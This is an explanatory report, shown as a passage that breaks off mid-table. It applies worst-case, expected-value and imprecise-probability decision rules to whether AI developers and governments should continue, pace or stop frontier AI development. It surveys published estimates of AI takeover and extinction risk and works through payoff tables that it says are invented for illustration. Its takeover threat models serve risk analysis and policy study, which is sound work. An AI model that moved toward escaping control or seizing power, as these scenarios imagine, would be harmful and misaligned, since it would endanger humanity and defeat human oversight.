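# Choosing AI policy when alignment may be very hard: worst-case, imprecise-probability and robust decision methods

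## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some AI developers and governments think that people may never find a way to keep very advanced AI systems under control, or may find one too late. They do not know how likely this is, but they must still decide whether to build such systems, slow down or stop, because the technology keeps improving while they deliberate. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for this situation. The rules require the chooser to know different things, and they can lead to different policies.

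*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including in the hard case where the system is more capable than they are. The AI developer Anthropic, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), compared the difficulty to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. People who check the work of a more capable system are in the novice's position.

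The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI systems at a given date and the developers who build them. A frontier developer controls only its own systems, so if it stops, its rivals may carry on. Stopping would also cut off its revenue and its access to the models it wants to study. Anthropic gives that access as a major reason it exists. It argues that the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that compelling evidence of large models' dangers would probably have to come from large models. Anthropic also concedes that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

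A government can require every company in its territory to slow down together, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor. Such a slowdown is usually called *pacing*, which means continuing to develop frontier AI, but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. The AI Futures Project argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the US government could require this of American companies with essentially no further preparation. It could not require it of foreign companies. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so a government has to write the rules before it knows.

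### Three scenarios and a burden of proof

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic described the difficulty of making advanced AI safe as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and divided that spectrum into three scenarios.

In *optimistic scenarios*, existing methods are largely sufficient for alignment. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In *intermediate scenarios*, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In *pessimistic scenarios*, AI safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem". People cannot control or dictate values to a system broadly more capable than they are, so they must not develop or deploy very advanced AI.

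Anthropic adds a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the right response could be to halt AI progress while putting collective effort into safety research. Years of delay can lead to a solution in this case, but if the problem is truly unsolvable, the extra time is all they provide. A developer who presses ahead today faces much the same danger either way, so this report uses *pessimistic scenario* for any possible world in which alignment of very advanced AI is unsolvable or too hard to solve in the time available.

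Anthropic thinks that signs of such a world may be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore argues that we should "act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" until there is sufficient evidence otherwise.

This is a rule about the burden of proof. Someone who thinks the pessimistic scenario is false has to show it, while someone who worries about it does not have to show that it is true. A drug regulator also presumes danger until trials show otherwise, but the law specifies what follows from that presumption (nobody may sell the drug) and what sort of evidence will lift it. Anthropic's sentence specifies neither. Acting as if one *may* be in a pessimistic scenario is compatible with training the next model under closer watch, and also with shutting the project down. And if dangerous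 systems could look safe until they are very powerful, it is hard to say what evidence, available early enough, would be sufficient. Two people could accept the sentence and still disagree about what a developer should do next. By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for pacing.

### How far the estimates differ

A policy would be easier to choose if someone could say how likely the danger is. Many people have tried, by quite different methods.

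The AI Futures Project gave numbers for a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It said the numbers were "for the sake of example" and that it was highly uncertain. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters, pooled the answers of 11 members by dropping the highest and the lowest and averaging the rest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It also cites a 2022 study that put a similar question to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The organisers ran another round of the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

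Newer figures exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers that a standing panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes a personal estimate that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, published in September 2026.

| Source | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
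| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | A full-speed takeoff of 1.5 years | 75% |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% |
| Grace and colleagues | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date in the main wording | Medians of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Grace and colleagues, citing the 2022 study | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% (medians) |
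| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-caused death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Hubinger, in Shendruk | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |

These people were answering different questions. A takeover that left most of humanity alive would count under the definitions used by the AI Futures Project and Samotsvety, but not under Hubinger's. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the survivors in charge would count only under the definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

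The periods matter as much as the events. Economists describe danger over time as a *hazard*, which here means the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. If the monthly hazards over some period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75 percent therefore corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39, as Gan calculates. Spread evenly over an 18-month takeoff, that comes to roughly 7.7 percent a month. Samotsvety's 25 percent, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, comes to about 0.03 percent a month. So a threefold gap in the headline numbers conceals a gap of some 250 times in average monthly danger. (Real danger would presumably bunch around the arrival of very capable systems, which makes the even spread unfair to Samotsvety.)

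Risk in these forecasts depends partly on what developers and governments do. The AI Futures Project's estimate falls from 75 percent to around 40 percent under the regulation it proposes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see five times as much danger by 2100 under rapid progress as under slow progress. A policy-maker therefore cannot determine the probability of catastrophe first and choose a policy afterwards.

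Estimates still differ widely when people are asked about the same event in the same words. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the same question about extinction or disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Their median was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Estimates from Samotsvety's 11 forecasters ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent, even though the forecasters knew one another's work and had discussed the subject for weeks.

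Some of the answers may not be very firm. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 47 percent of those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general gave it at least a 10 percent chance. Among those asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, 51 percent did. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the four-point gap could be chance, but the results give little confidence that anyone's estimate is accurate to the percentage point.

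Kauk also put the general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, with far less spread. This is weak evidence about the risk because the models' training data probably included the published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

Researchers at the leading laboratories tend to give higher risk estimates than survey respondents do. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as putting the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 percent, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. It also cites a reported estimate of 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes neither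 regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Shendruk objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection seems right about the numbers, because there is no record of past civilisations that built superhuman AI, so nobody can count how often it ended badly. But it applies to low estimates as much as high ones, so the lack of data is no reason to put the danger at zero.

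These figures are all probabilities of disaster, not of the pessimistic scenario, which is another gap and may be the most important one for choosing a policy. They combine the difficulty of alignment with guesses about how people will behave. A 10 percent chance of disaster could mean a 10 percent chance that alignment is unsolvable, with disaster certain if it is. It could also mean a 50 percent chance that alignment is unsolvable and, if it is, an 80 percent chance that developers stop in time. Two forecasters with these views would report the same number but have very different reasons for wanting a developer to stop.

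### Expected value, risk and Knightian uncertainty

When the odds are known, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*. An option's expected value is the sum of the values *v* of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability *p*, or *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ and so on.

The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, about a thousandth of the world's population. Gowers is unsure how worried to be, but does not need to know whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent, because a reduction of that size would justify the small effort of a few mathematicians.

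Stopping frontier development would involve a substantial loss, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the level of risk. Suppose that a precaution would remove the danger entirely but cause a loss 4 percent as large as that from a catastrophe. It is worth taking if the catastrophe is more than 4 percent likely. If the estimates above all concerned the same event, someone who trusted the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would refuse the precaution, and someone who trusted the median AI researcher would accept it. Each can use expected value to choose once they have accepted an estimate, but it doesn't help them decide whose estimate to trust.

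In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished two conditions that are often both called "risk". *Risk* in Knight's sense is measurable, like the odds at roulette or an insurer's figures for house fires. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, the chooser can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. In intermediate cases, the chooser has partial knowledge, such as that a probability lies between 1 and 10 percent. A *credal set*, the set of probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out, represents this partial knowledge. The alignment problem involves Knightian uncertainty or an intermediate case, because Anthropic's three scenarios give a usable list of possibilities, but the event is new and nobody can repeat it to collect statistics.

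An old suggestion for such cases is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. This gives the pessimistic one of Anthropic's three scenarios a probability of one third. But Anthropic also divides the intermediate scenarios into "medium-easy" and "medium-hard" ones. Counting those separately lowers the probability of the pessimistic scenario to a quarter, without any new evidence about AI.

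Many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, and Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the difference can be impossible to reconcile with expected value. Ellsberg imagined an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. A player draws one ball and may bet on its colour:

| Gamble | Pays $100 for | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
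| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically choose A over B and D over C, but no single assignment of probabilities is consistent with both choices. Preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black. Preferring D to C implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow and, since yellow appears on both sides, that black is more likely than red.

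Defenders of expected value conclude that people who choose A and D are making a mistake, because a yellow ball wins under both C and D and so should not affect the choice between them. But a player who compares the lowest chance of winning each gamble might offer will always pick A and D. A guarantees a one-third chance and B guarantees none, while D guarantees two-thirds and C only one-third. Whether this way of choosing is reasonable or too cautious remains in dispute. A government that accepts a known loss to avoid depending on the unknown odds of alignment is reasoning in a similar way, but it doesn't know the limits of its uncertainty as Ellsberg's player does, who knows that exactly 60 balls are in doubt.

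### Possible but not certain

Nobody knows whether the pessimistic scenario is true. Setting it aside until someone proves it, or assuming that it is true, would make the problem simpler, but either approach treats the question as settled and makes it impossible to learn.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why. If a chooser gives the pessimistic scenario a 10 percent chance, the odds are 1 to 9. A test result four times as likely in that scenario as outside it changes the odds to 4 to 9, which raises the probability to about 31 percent. A chooser who started at zero or 100 percent would stay there, no matter how many tests were run or what they showed.

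Ignoring the scenario also reverses Anthropic's burden of proof, because development then continues until someone demonstrates the danger, which may happen too late to act on. Treating the scenario as fact leaves nothing to decide, because nobody should build very advanced AI if alignment is impossible. The gains in medicine or living standards that such systems might bring in an optimistic world would not count, and research into whether alignment is possible would be pointless because the answer is already assumed. Someone who thinks the scenario is merely possible may still favour stopping, but only after comparing the outcomes of stopping and continuing in each world that might be the real one.

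## Setting out the options, the possible worlds and the payoffs

To compare stopping with continuing, a developer needs a list of options, a list of the worlds that might be the real one, and a judgment of how each option turns out in each world. Decision theorists put these in a table, with a row for each option, a column for each world and a *payoff* in each cell.

In this example, a frontier developer has three options. It can stay at the frontier at full speed, stay there but pace its work, or leave, meaning it stops building frontier systems. The possible worlds differ in how hard alignment turns out to be. "Easy" and "middling" correspond to Anthropic's optimistic and intermediate scenarios, and "hard" to the pessimistic one. The payoff is the value of the outcome for the world, not the developer's profit, on a scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 100.

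| Option | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at full speed | 95 | 55 | 5 |
| Stay but pace | 92 | 65 | 8 |
| Leave the frontier | 85 | 45 | *s* (start with 10) |

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, so the 65 is not a finding about pacing. Anyone who disagrees with an entry can change it and redo the sums.

Each entry is an average over possible outcomes. If catastrophe and the best outcome were the only possibilities, a payoff of 55 would mean a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

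### What the entries assume about rivals

In the easy world, rivals keep developing AI in all three rows and end up with aligned systems, so the developer's choice matters little. Full speed brings the benefits soonest, and pacing delays them slightly. If the developer leaves, its market goes to firms that may take less care to prevent misuse.

In the middling world, pacing scores 65, ten points more than full speed. This assumes that the developer's lead is long enough for it to slow down without being overtaken. If less careful rivals did overtake it, 65 would be too high. The gain also depends on how much the extra time improves safety. In one policy that Gan studies, a laboratory does only safety research at first and then follows the same schedule as it would at full speed. The risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent under this policy, but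 only if safety research is productive enough. Leaving scores 45 because rivals carry on without the developer's safety research on frontier models.

In the hard world, things go well only if nobody builds very advanced systems. The 5 and the 8 reflect a slim chance that everyone stops anyway. The payoff from leaving, *s*, depends almost entirely on what other people do next. A value of 10 assumes that rivals mostly carry on and the departure removes one source of danger and perhaps delays the others a little. *s* could be far higher if the departure persuaded rivals or governments to stop, or lower than 5 if it left the field to the least careful firms and removed the researchers most likely to notice the danger.

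This is why *s* is the disputed number. Reasonable people might change the other entries by five or ten points, but they could put *s* almost anywhere on the lower half of the scale, and some would go higher. The dispute is largely about politics and competition, so better knowledge of how neural networks work would not settle it.

### A baseline with one set of probabilities

Suppose the developer gives the hard world a 35 percent chance and the easy and middling worlds 32.5 percent each. Pacing then has the highest expected value, at 0.325 × 92 + 0.325 × 65 + 0.35 × 8, or 53.8, compared with 50.5 for full speed and 45.8 for leaving.

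Leaving scores 42.25 + 0.35*s*, which means that it overtakes pacing only if *s* exceeds about 33. The threshold moves a good deal with the probability of the hard world (the other two still share the remainder equally):

| Chance that alignment is hard | Leaving beats pacing if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | No possible value |
| 20% | 62.0 |
| 35% | 33.1 |
| 50% | 21.5 |
| 75% | 12.5 |

If *s* remains at 10, the hard world has to be about 87 percent likely before leaving is the better choice. So a developer can be very pessimistic about alignment and still have a reason to stay, if it is also pessimistic about its rivals. This result is slightly uncomfortable because the developer is judging the effects of its own departure and has a commercial interest in finding them small.

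The choice between full speed and pacing does not depend on *s*. Compared with full speed, pacing scores three points lower in the easy world, ten higher in the middling one and three higher in the hard one. If the hard world is 35 percent likely, full speed has the higher expected payoff only if the easy world is more than 58 percent likely and the middling one less than 7 percent.

### What expected-value models of AI risk conclude

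Real payoffs would have to come from some account of what AI is worth and what a catastrophe would cost. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asked how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate *g* of 10 percent and carries a chance *δ* of extinction of 1 percent. Society should continue as long as

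*v*(*c*) ≤ *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises. Here *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should stop when *v* reaches that level.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a coefficient *γ*. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then rises slowly, and the best policy is to use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At *γ* = 2, the wellbeing that consumption can bring has a ceiling, and the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is only 5 and society should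 stop at once for both values of *γ*. Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent figures as "completely made up", so the lesson is that the best policy depends heavily on them.

In a second version, society faces the danger once, when it adopts AI. It should adopt AI if (1 − *δ*) times the value of a world with successful AI is greater than the value of a world without AI. At *γ* = 2, with growth rising from 2 to 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption would raise that to only 7.1 percent, because of the ceiling on the value of consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit at 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Longer life is not subject to that ceiling, and Jones points out that it is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

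The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the argument from mortality much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a chance *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means when *x* is below 97 percent. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The 97 percent limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and it falls to 33 percent in a variant where people gain only 20 years.

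These limits bear directly on *s*. At the highest acceptable risk, building very advanced AI is exactly as good as never building it. So if catastrophe scores 0 and success scores 100, never building it scores 100 minus that risk in percent. This is roughly what *s* would be if the developer's departure led everyone to stop for good.

| Model | What success brings | Highest acceptable risk | Score of a world that never builds it |
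|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth, *γ* close to 1 | 35% | 65 |
| Jones | 10% growth, *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 95 |
| Jones | 10% growth, *γ* = 2, half the death rate | 29% | 71 |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 3 |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% | 67 |

In the baseline, leaving won only if *s* exceeded 33. On Bostrom's main assumption, *s* could not exceed 33 even if every rival stopped, unless the rivals later found a solution and started again. On Jones's assumptions, it could. Two people can therefore agree completely about how rivals would behave and still disagree about *s*, because one thinks an ordinary human future is a death sentence and the other thinks it is nearly as good as a transformed one.

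The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, most of what living people want, and their consent. Haggstrom thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for a very long life. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction to existing people and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Still, the objection seems right as a warning against using 97 percent as a guide to policy, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent and most of the people who would bear the risk from AI have not been asked for theirs.

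Counting future people can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with *γ* = 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because the longer lives of later generations count too.

### Caution without a worst-case rule

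Pacing won the baseline comparison on expected value, with no extra weight on the worst outcome. The same reasoning can support large precautions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that people will develop AI anyway and asked what they should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

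How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, up to half of which could be removed by spending. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile in about 65 percent of the runs. These figures give no weight to future generations.

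In 33 percent of the runs the best amount was zero. Spending is not worthwhile if, approximately,

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing.

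Jones's argument for spending on safety research is therefore weakest in the pessimistic scenario, where research can remove little or none of the risk. In that scenario, the case for caution has to rest on delaying very advanced AI or not building it, so it also depends on what rivals do.

Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, and some have used this to argue for preventing catastrophes at almost any cost. Shulman and Thornley show that even ordinary cost-benefit analysis calls for governments to spend much more on prevention. Someone who rejects both longtermism and worst-case reasoning may therefore still have to accept considerable caution.

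### Errors in setting up the table

Some of the most important choices come before any calculation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts get attention and how much risk counts as acceptable. Likewise, the calculations in a decision table can be correct and the answer still wrong because of what the author left out.

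One common mistake is to omit an option. Bostrom's 97 percent limit comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, and Bostrom goes on to add the option of waiting. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best time to launch is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

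or immediately if this is not positive. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 percent. The two-option comparison would have recommended launching on the first day, at 50 percent.

Waiting helps only if the risk falls. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best choice at a 50 percent risk with no safety progress is to launch at once. If future years of life are discounted by 3 percent a year, the best choice is never to launch. This sensitivity to the discount rate is a good reason not to rely on the recommendation in this case, which is the closest to the pessimistic scenario.

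Jones notes that the model of growth and extinction in *The AI Dilemma* leaves out delay and safety research. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the results on pausing. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice for some parameter values.

The running example also omits the option of continuing with a commitment to stop if tests point to the hard world. Bostrom models a similar case, in which a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. Testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one scenario and lengthens it from 3.9 to about 5 years in another. Expected value rises in both, because the developer launches early after good results and delays after bad ones.

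Suppose that, in the running example, a commitment of this kind raised pacing's payoff in the hard world from 8 to 20 and changed nothing else. Pacing would then score 58.0, and *s* would have to exceed 45 for leaving to score higher. This assumption overstates the commitment's benefit, since false alarms would lower pacing's payoff in the other two worlds. The developer would also have to honor the commitment once the results came in, as Bostrom notes.

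Another mistake is to treat rivals as fixed. Jones's and Bostrom's models contain no rivals. Gan represents the rival as a deadline, with no advance allowed to arrive more than 12 months late, and this deadline doesn't change in response to what the laboratory does. Real competitors might speed up when they see a chance to overtake, or slow down because they feel less pressure. Bostrom discusses both possibilities outside the formal model. A pause may push work towards "less scrupulous actors", and a leader's pause ends when a competitor catches up, but a competitor may also agree to halt if the case for precaution is strong enough.

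A developer can make its assumption about rivals explicit by breaking *s* into parts. Suppose the developer's departure leads everyone else to stop with probability *q*, and the payoff in the hard world is 80 if they all stop and 5 otherwise. Then *s* = 80*q* + 5(1 − *q*). The starting value of 10 implies that *q* is about 7 percent, and the threshold of 33 implies about 37 percent. It is more useful to argue about whether a departure has a 7 or a 37 percent chance of stopping the race than about whether *s* is 10 or 33. The entries for pacing need to be broken down in the same way, because rivals may respond to pacing too.

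A planner can also merge worlds until the worst case disappears. Suppose a developer finds the line between "middling" and "hard" too blurry and combines them into a single "not easy" world, averaging the payoffs by their baseline probabilities:

| Option | Easy | Not easy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at full speed | 95 | 29 |
| Stay but pace | 92 | 35 |
| Leave the frontier | 85 | 27 |

The expected values have not changed, so someone who uses only expected value will not notice any difference. But the lowest payoff for pacing has risen from 8 to 35, although nobody has made the world safer. Leaving had the highest worst-case payoff of the three options and now has the lowest, so someone who compares only worst cases would switch from leaving to pacing.

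Jones and Bostrom similarly merge outcomes by treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

Splitting worlds too finely also causes problems. A planner can always imagine a world in which every option ends in catastrophe, and adding it makes all the worst cases equal, so comparing them no longer helps to choose between options. A reasonable test is whether a distinction changes which option is best. The running example needs all three columns because full speed is best in the easy world, pacing is best in the middling one, and leaving is best in the hard one when *s* is 10.

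## Describing uncertainty with a range of probabilities

The baseline assigned the hard world a 35 percent chance, and pacing beat leaving unless *s*, the payoff from leaving in that world, was above about 33. Nobody has evidence good enough to defend 35 percent against someone who prefers 25 or 50. A developer who admits this can replace the single probability with a credal set and see which choices hold up under every probability in it.

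In what follows, the chance of the hard world can be anything from 10 to 60 percent, and the easy and middling worlds split the rest equally. Each value in that range gives one probability distribution in the set. These bounds, like the payoffs, are invented.

### Where the bounds come from

In practice, the bounds would often come from disagreement among experts. Averaging their estimates can produce opinions that none of them holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example that can be adapted to AI policy. Suppose two advisers estimate the chance that alignment is hard and the chance that rivals would ignore a pause, and both think the two are unrelated. One adviser puts each chance at one third, and the other puts each at two thirds. The chance that both are true is then 1/9 for the first adviser and 4/9 for the second, which averages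 to about 28 percent. But the averaged chance of each is 50 percent, so if the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25 percent. The averages therefore imply a link between technical difficulty and rivals' behaviour that neither adviser believes in. Keeping both advisers' estimates in a set avoids this.

Samotsvety's forecasters disagreed so widely that a range that included all their estimates would do little to settle which policy to choose. Someone therefore has to judge which estimates the evidence rules out.

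Probability estimates can differ as much between models as between experts. Modeling alignment as an ordinary engineering problem might yield a 10 percent probability that it is very hard, while modeling it as controlling a more capable opponent might yield 60 percent. There is no track record to show which model deserves more trust.

Bounds also appear when someone can estimate the probability of each of two events but doesn't know how the events are related. For example, a developer might think alignment is hard only if existing methods fail and nobody finds a replacement in time, and put the chance of the first at 60 percent and the second at 50 percent. Without knowing how they are related, it can say only that the chance of both is between 10 and 50 percent. The chance is at least 10 percent because the two probabilities add up to 110 percent, and at most 50 percent because both events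 can't be more likely than the second alone.

And sometimes the evidence is just thin. The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to insist on an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. (Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would have one anyway, for reasons that come up below.)

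### Weights, best guesses and learning

Attaching weights to the members of the set, so that 30 percent counts as more plausible than 60, for example, turns the set back into a single number. If *μ*(*p*) is the weight on each probability *p*, the overall probability is the sum of all the *μ*(*p*) × *p*. Equal weights on every value from 10 to 60 percent give 35 percent, which is the baseline again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who decides by this average cannot make the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn problem either.

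Having a credal set differs from having a single probability in attitude as well as arithmetic. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes having indeterminate beliefs from distrusting exact numbers, allowing for model error or thinking an estimate might change on reflection. Someone can have all of those doubts and still have a best guess, but a person with a credal set suspends judgment among the probabilities in it.

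When new evidence arrives, the chooser applies Bayes' theorem to each member of the set separately. The test result that raised a 10 percent chance to 31 percent in the earlier example would raise the 60 percent member to 86 percent. A result only a quarter as likely in the hard world as in the others would lower the 10 percent member to 3 percent and the 60 percent member to 27 percent.

### Options that every member rejects

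*Maximality* is a cautious extension of expected value to sets. Write *C* for the credal set and *E*<sub>*P*</sub>(*a*) for the expected value of option *a* under a member *P*. Option *a* is impermissible if there is some alternative *b* such that

*E*<sub>*P*</sub>(*b*) > *E*<sub>*P*</sub>(*a*) for every *P* in *C*.

Otherwise *a* is permissible. In the running example, let *p* be the chance of the hard world. The other two worlds each have a chance of (1 − *p*)/2, so pacing has an expected value of (92 + 65)(1 − *p*)/2 + 8*p*. Doing the same for all three options gives:

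- Full speed: 75 − 70*p*
- Pacing: 78.5 − 70.5*p*
- Leaving: 65 − (65 − *s*)*p*

Pacing beats full speed by 3.5 − 0.5*p* points. The gap is 3.45 points when *p* is 10 percent and 3.2 when *p* is 60 percent, so full speed is impermissible whatever *s* is.

Pacing beats leaving by 13.5 − (*s* + 5.5)*p*, which is positive when

*s* < 13.5/*p* − 5.5.

This condition is hardest to meet when *p* is at its highest, 60 percent, where it becomes *s* < 22.5 − 5.5, or *s* < 17. If *s* is below 17, pacing is better under every member and is therefore the only permissible option. If *s* is above 17, leaving is better when *p* is high and pacing is better when it is low. Leaving would be better under every member only if *s* were above 129.5, but the scale stops at 100. Both options are therefore permissible under maximality when *s* is 17 or more.

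The two options have to be compared under each member of the set separately. At *s* = 10, pacing's expected value runs from 36.2 to 71.5 over the set and leaving's from 32 to 59.5. Pacing is ahead by at least 4.2 points under every member, but the ranges alone don't show this because they overlap so much. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, discusses interval dominance, a rule that compares only the ranges, and notes that it eliminates fewer options, arguably too few.

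When both options are permissible, the developer isn't indifferent between them. If it were, a small bonus to either option would decide the choice. But at *s* = 25, both options remain permissible even if pacing's payoff rises by one point in every world, because leaving would still be 3.8 points better at the top of the range.

The result that full speed is the worse choice under every distribution in the set also depends on the equal split. If the hard world has a 10 percent chance and the middling one less than about 18 percent, full speed beats pacing. A developer who thinks the evidence allows those probabilities has to include them in the set, which makes full speed permissible again.

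### E-admissibility and the problem of half measures

A stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, permits option *a* only if there is at least one *P* in *C* such that

*E*<sub>*P*</sub>(*a*) ≥ *E*<sub>*P*</sub>(*b*) for every alternative *b*.

A single member has to rank *a* first. Under maximality, *a* is permissible unless every member ranks the same alternative above it, so *a* can match or beat different alternatives under different members. Troffaes notes that the rules always agree when there are two options. They also agree on the three options in the running example, because every permissible option has at least one member that ranks it first.

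They come apart when there is a half measure on the menu. Set *s* at 30 and add a freeze, in which the developer stays in business but trains nothing more capable than its current models. Give the freeze payoffs of 87, 54 and 18 in the easy, middling and hard worlds:

| Option | Expected value at *p* = 10% | At *p* = 38% | At *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay but pace | 71.5 | 51.7 | 36.2 |
| Leave the frontier | 61.5 | 51.7 | 44.0 |
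| Freeze | 65.3 | 50.6 | 39.0 |

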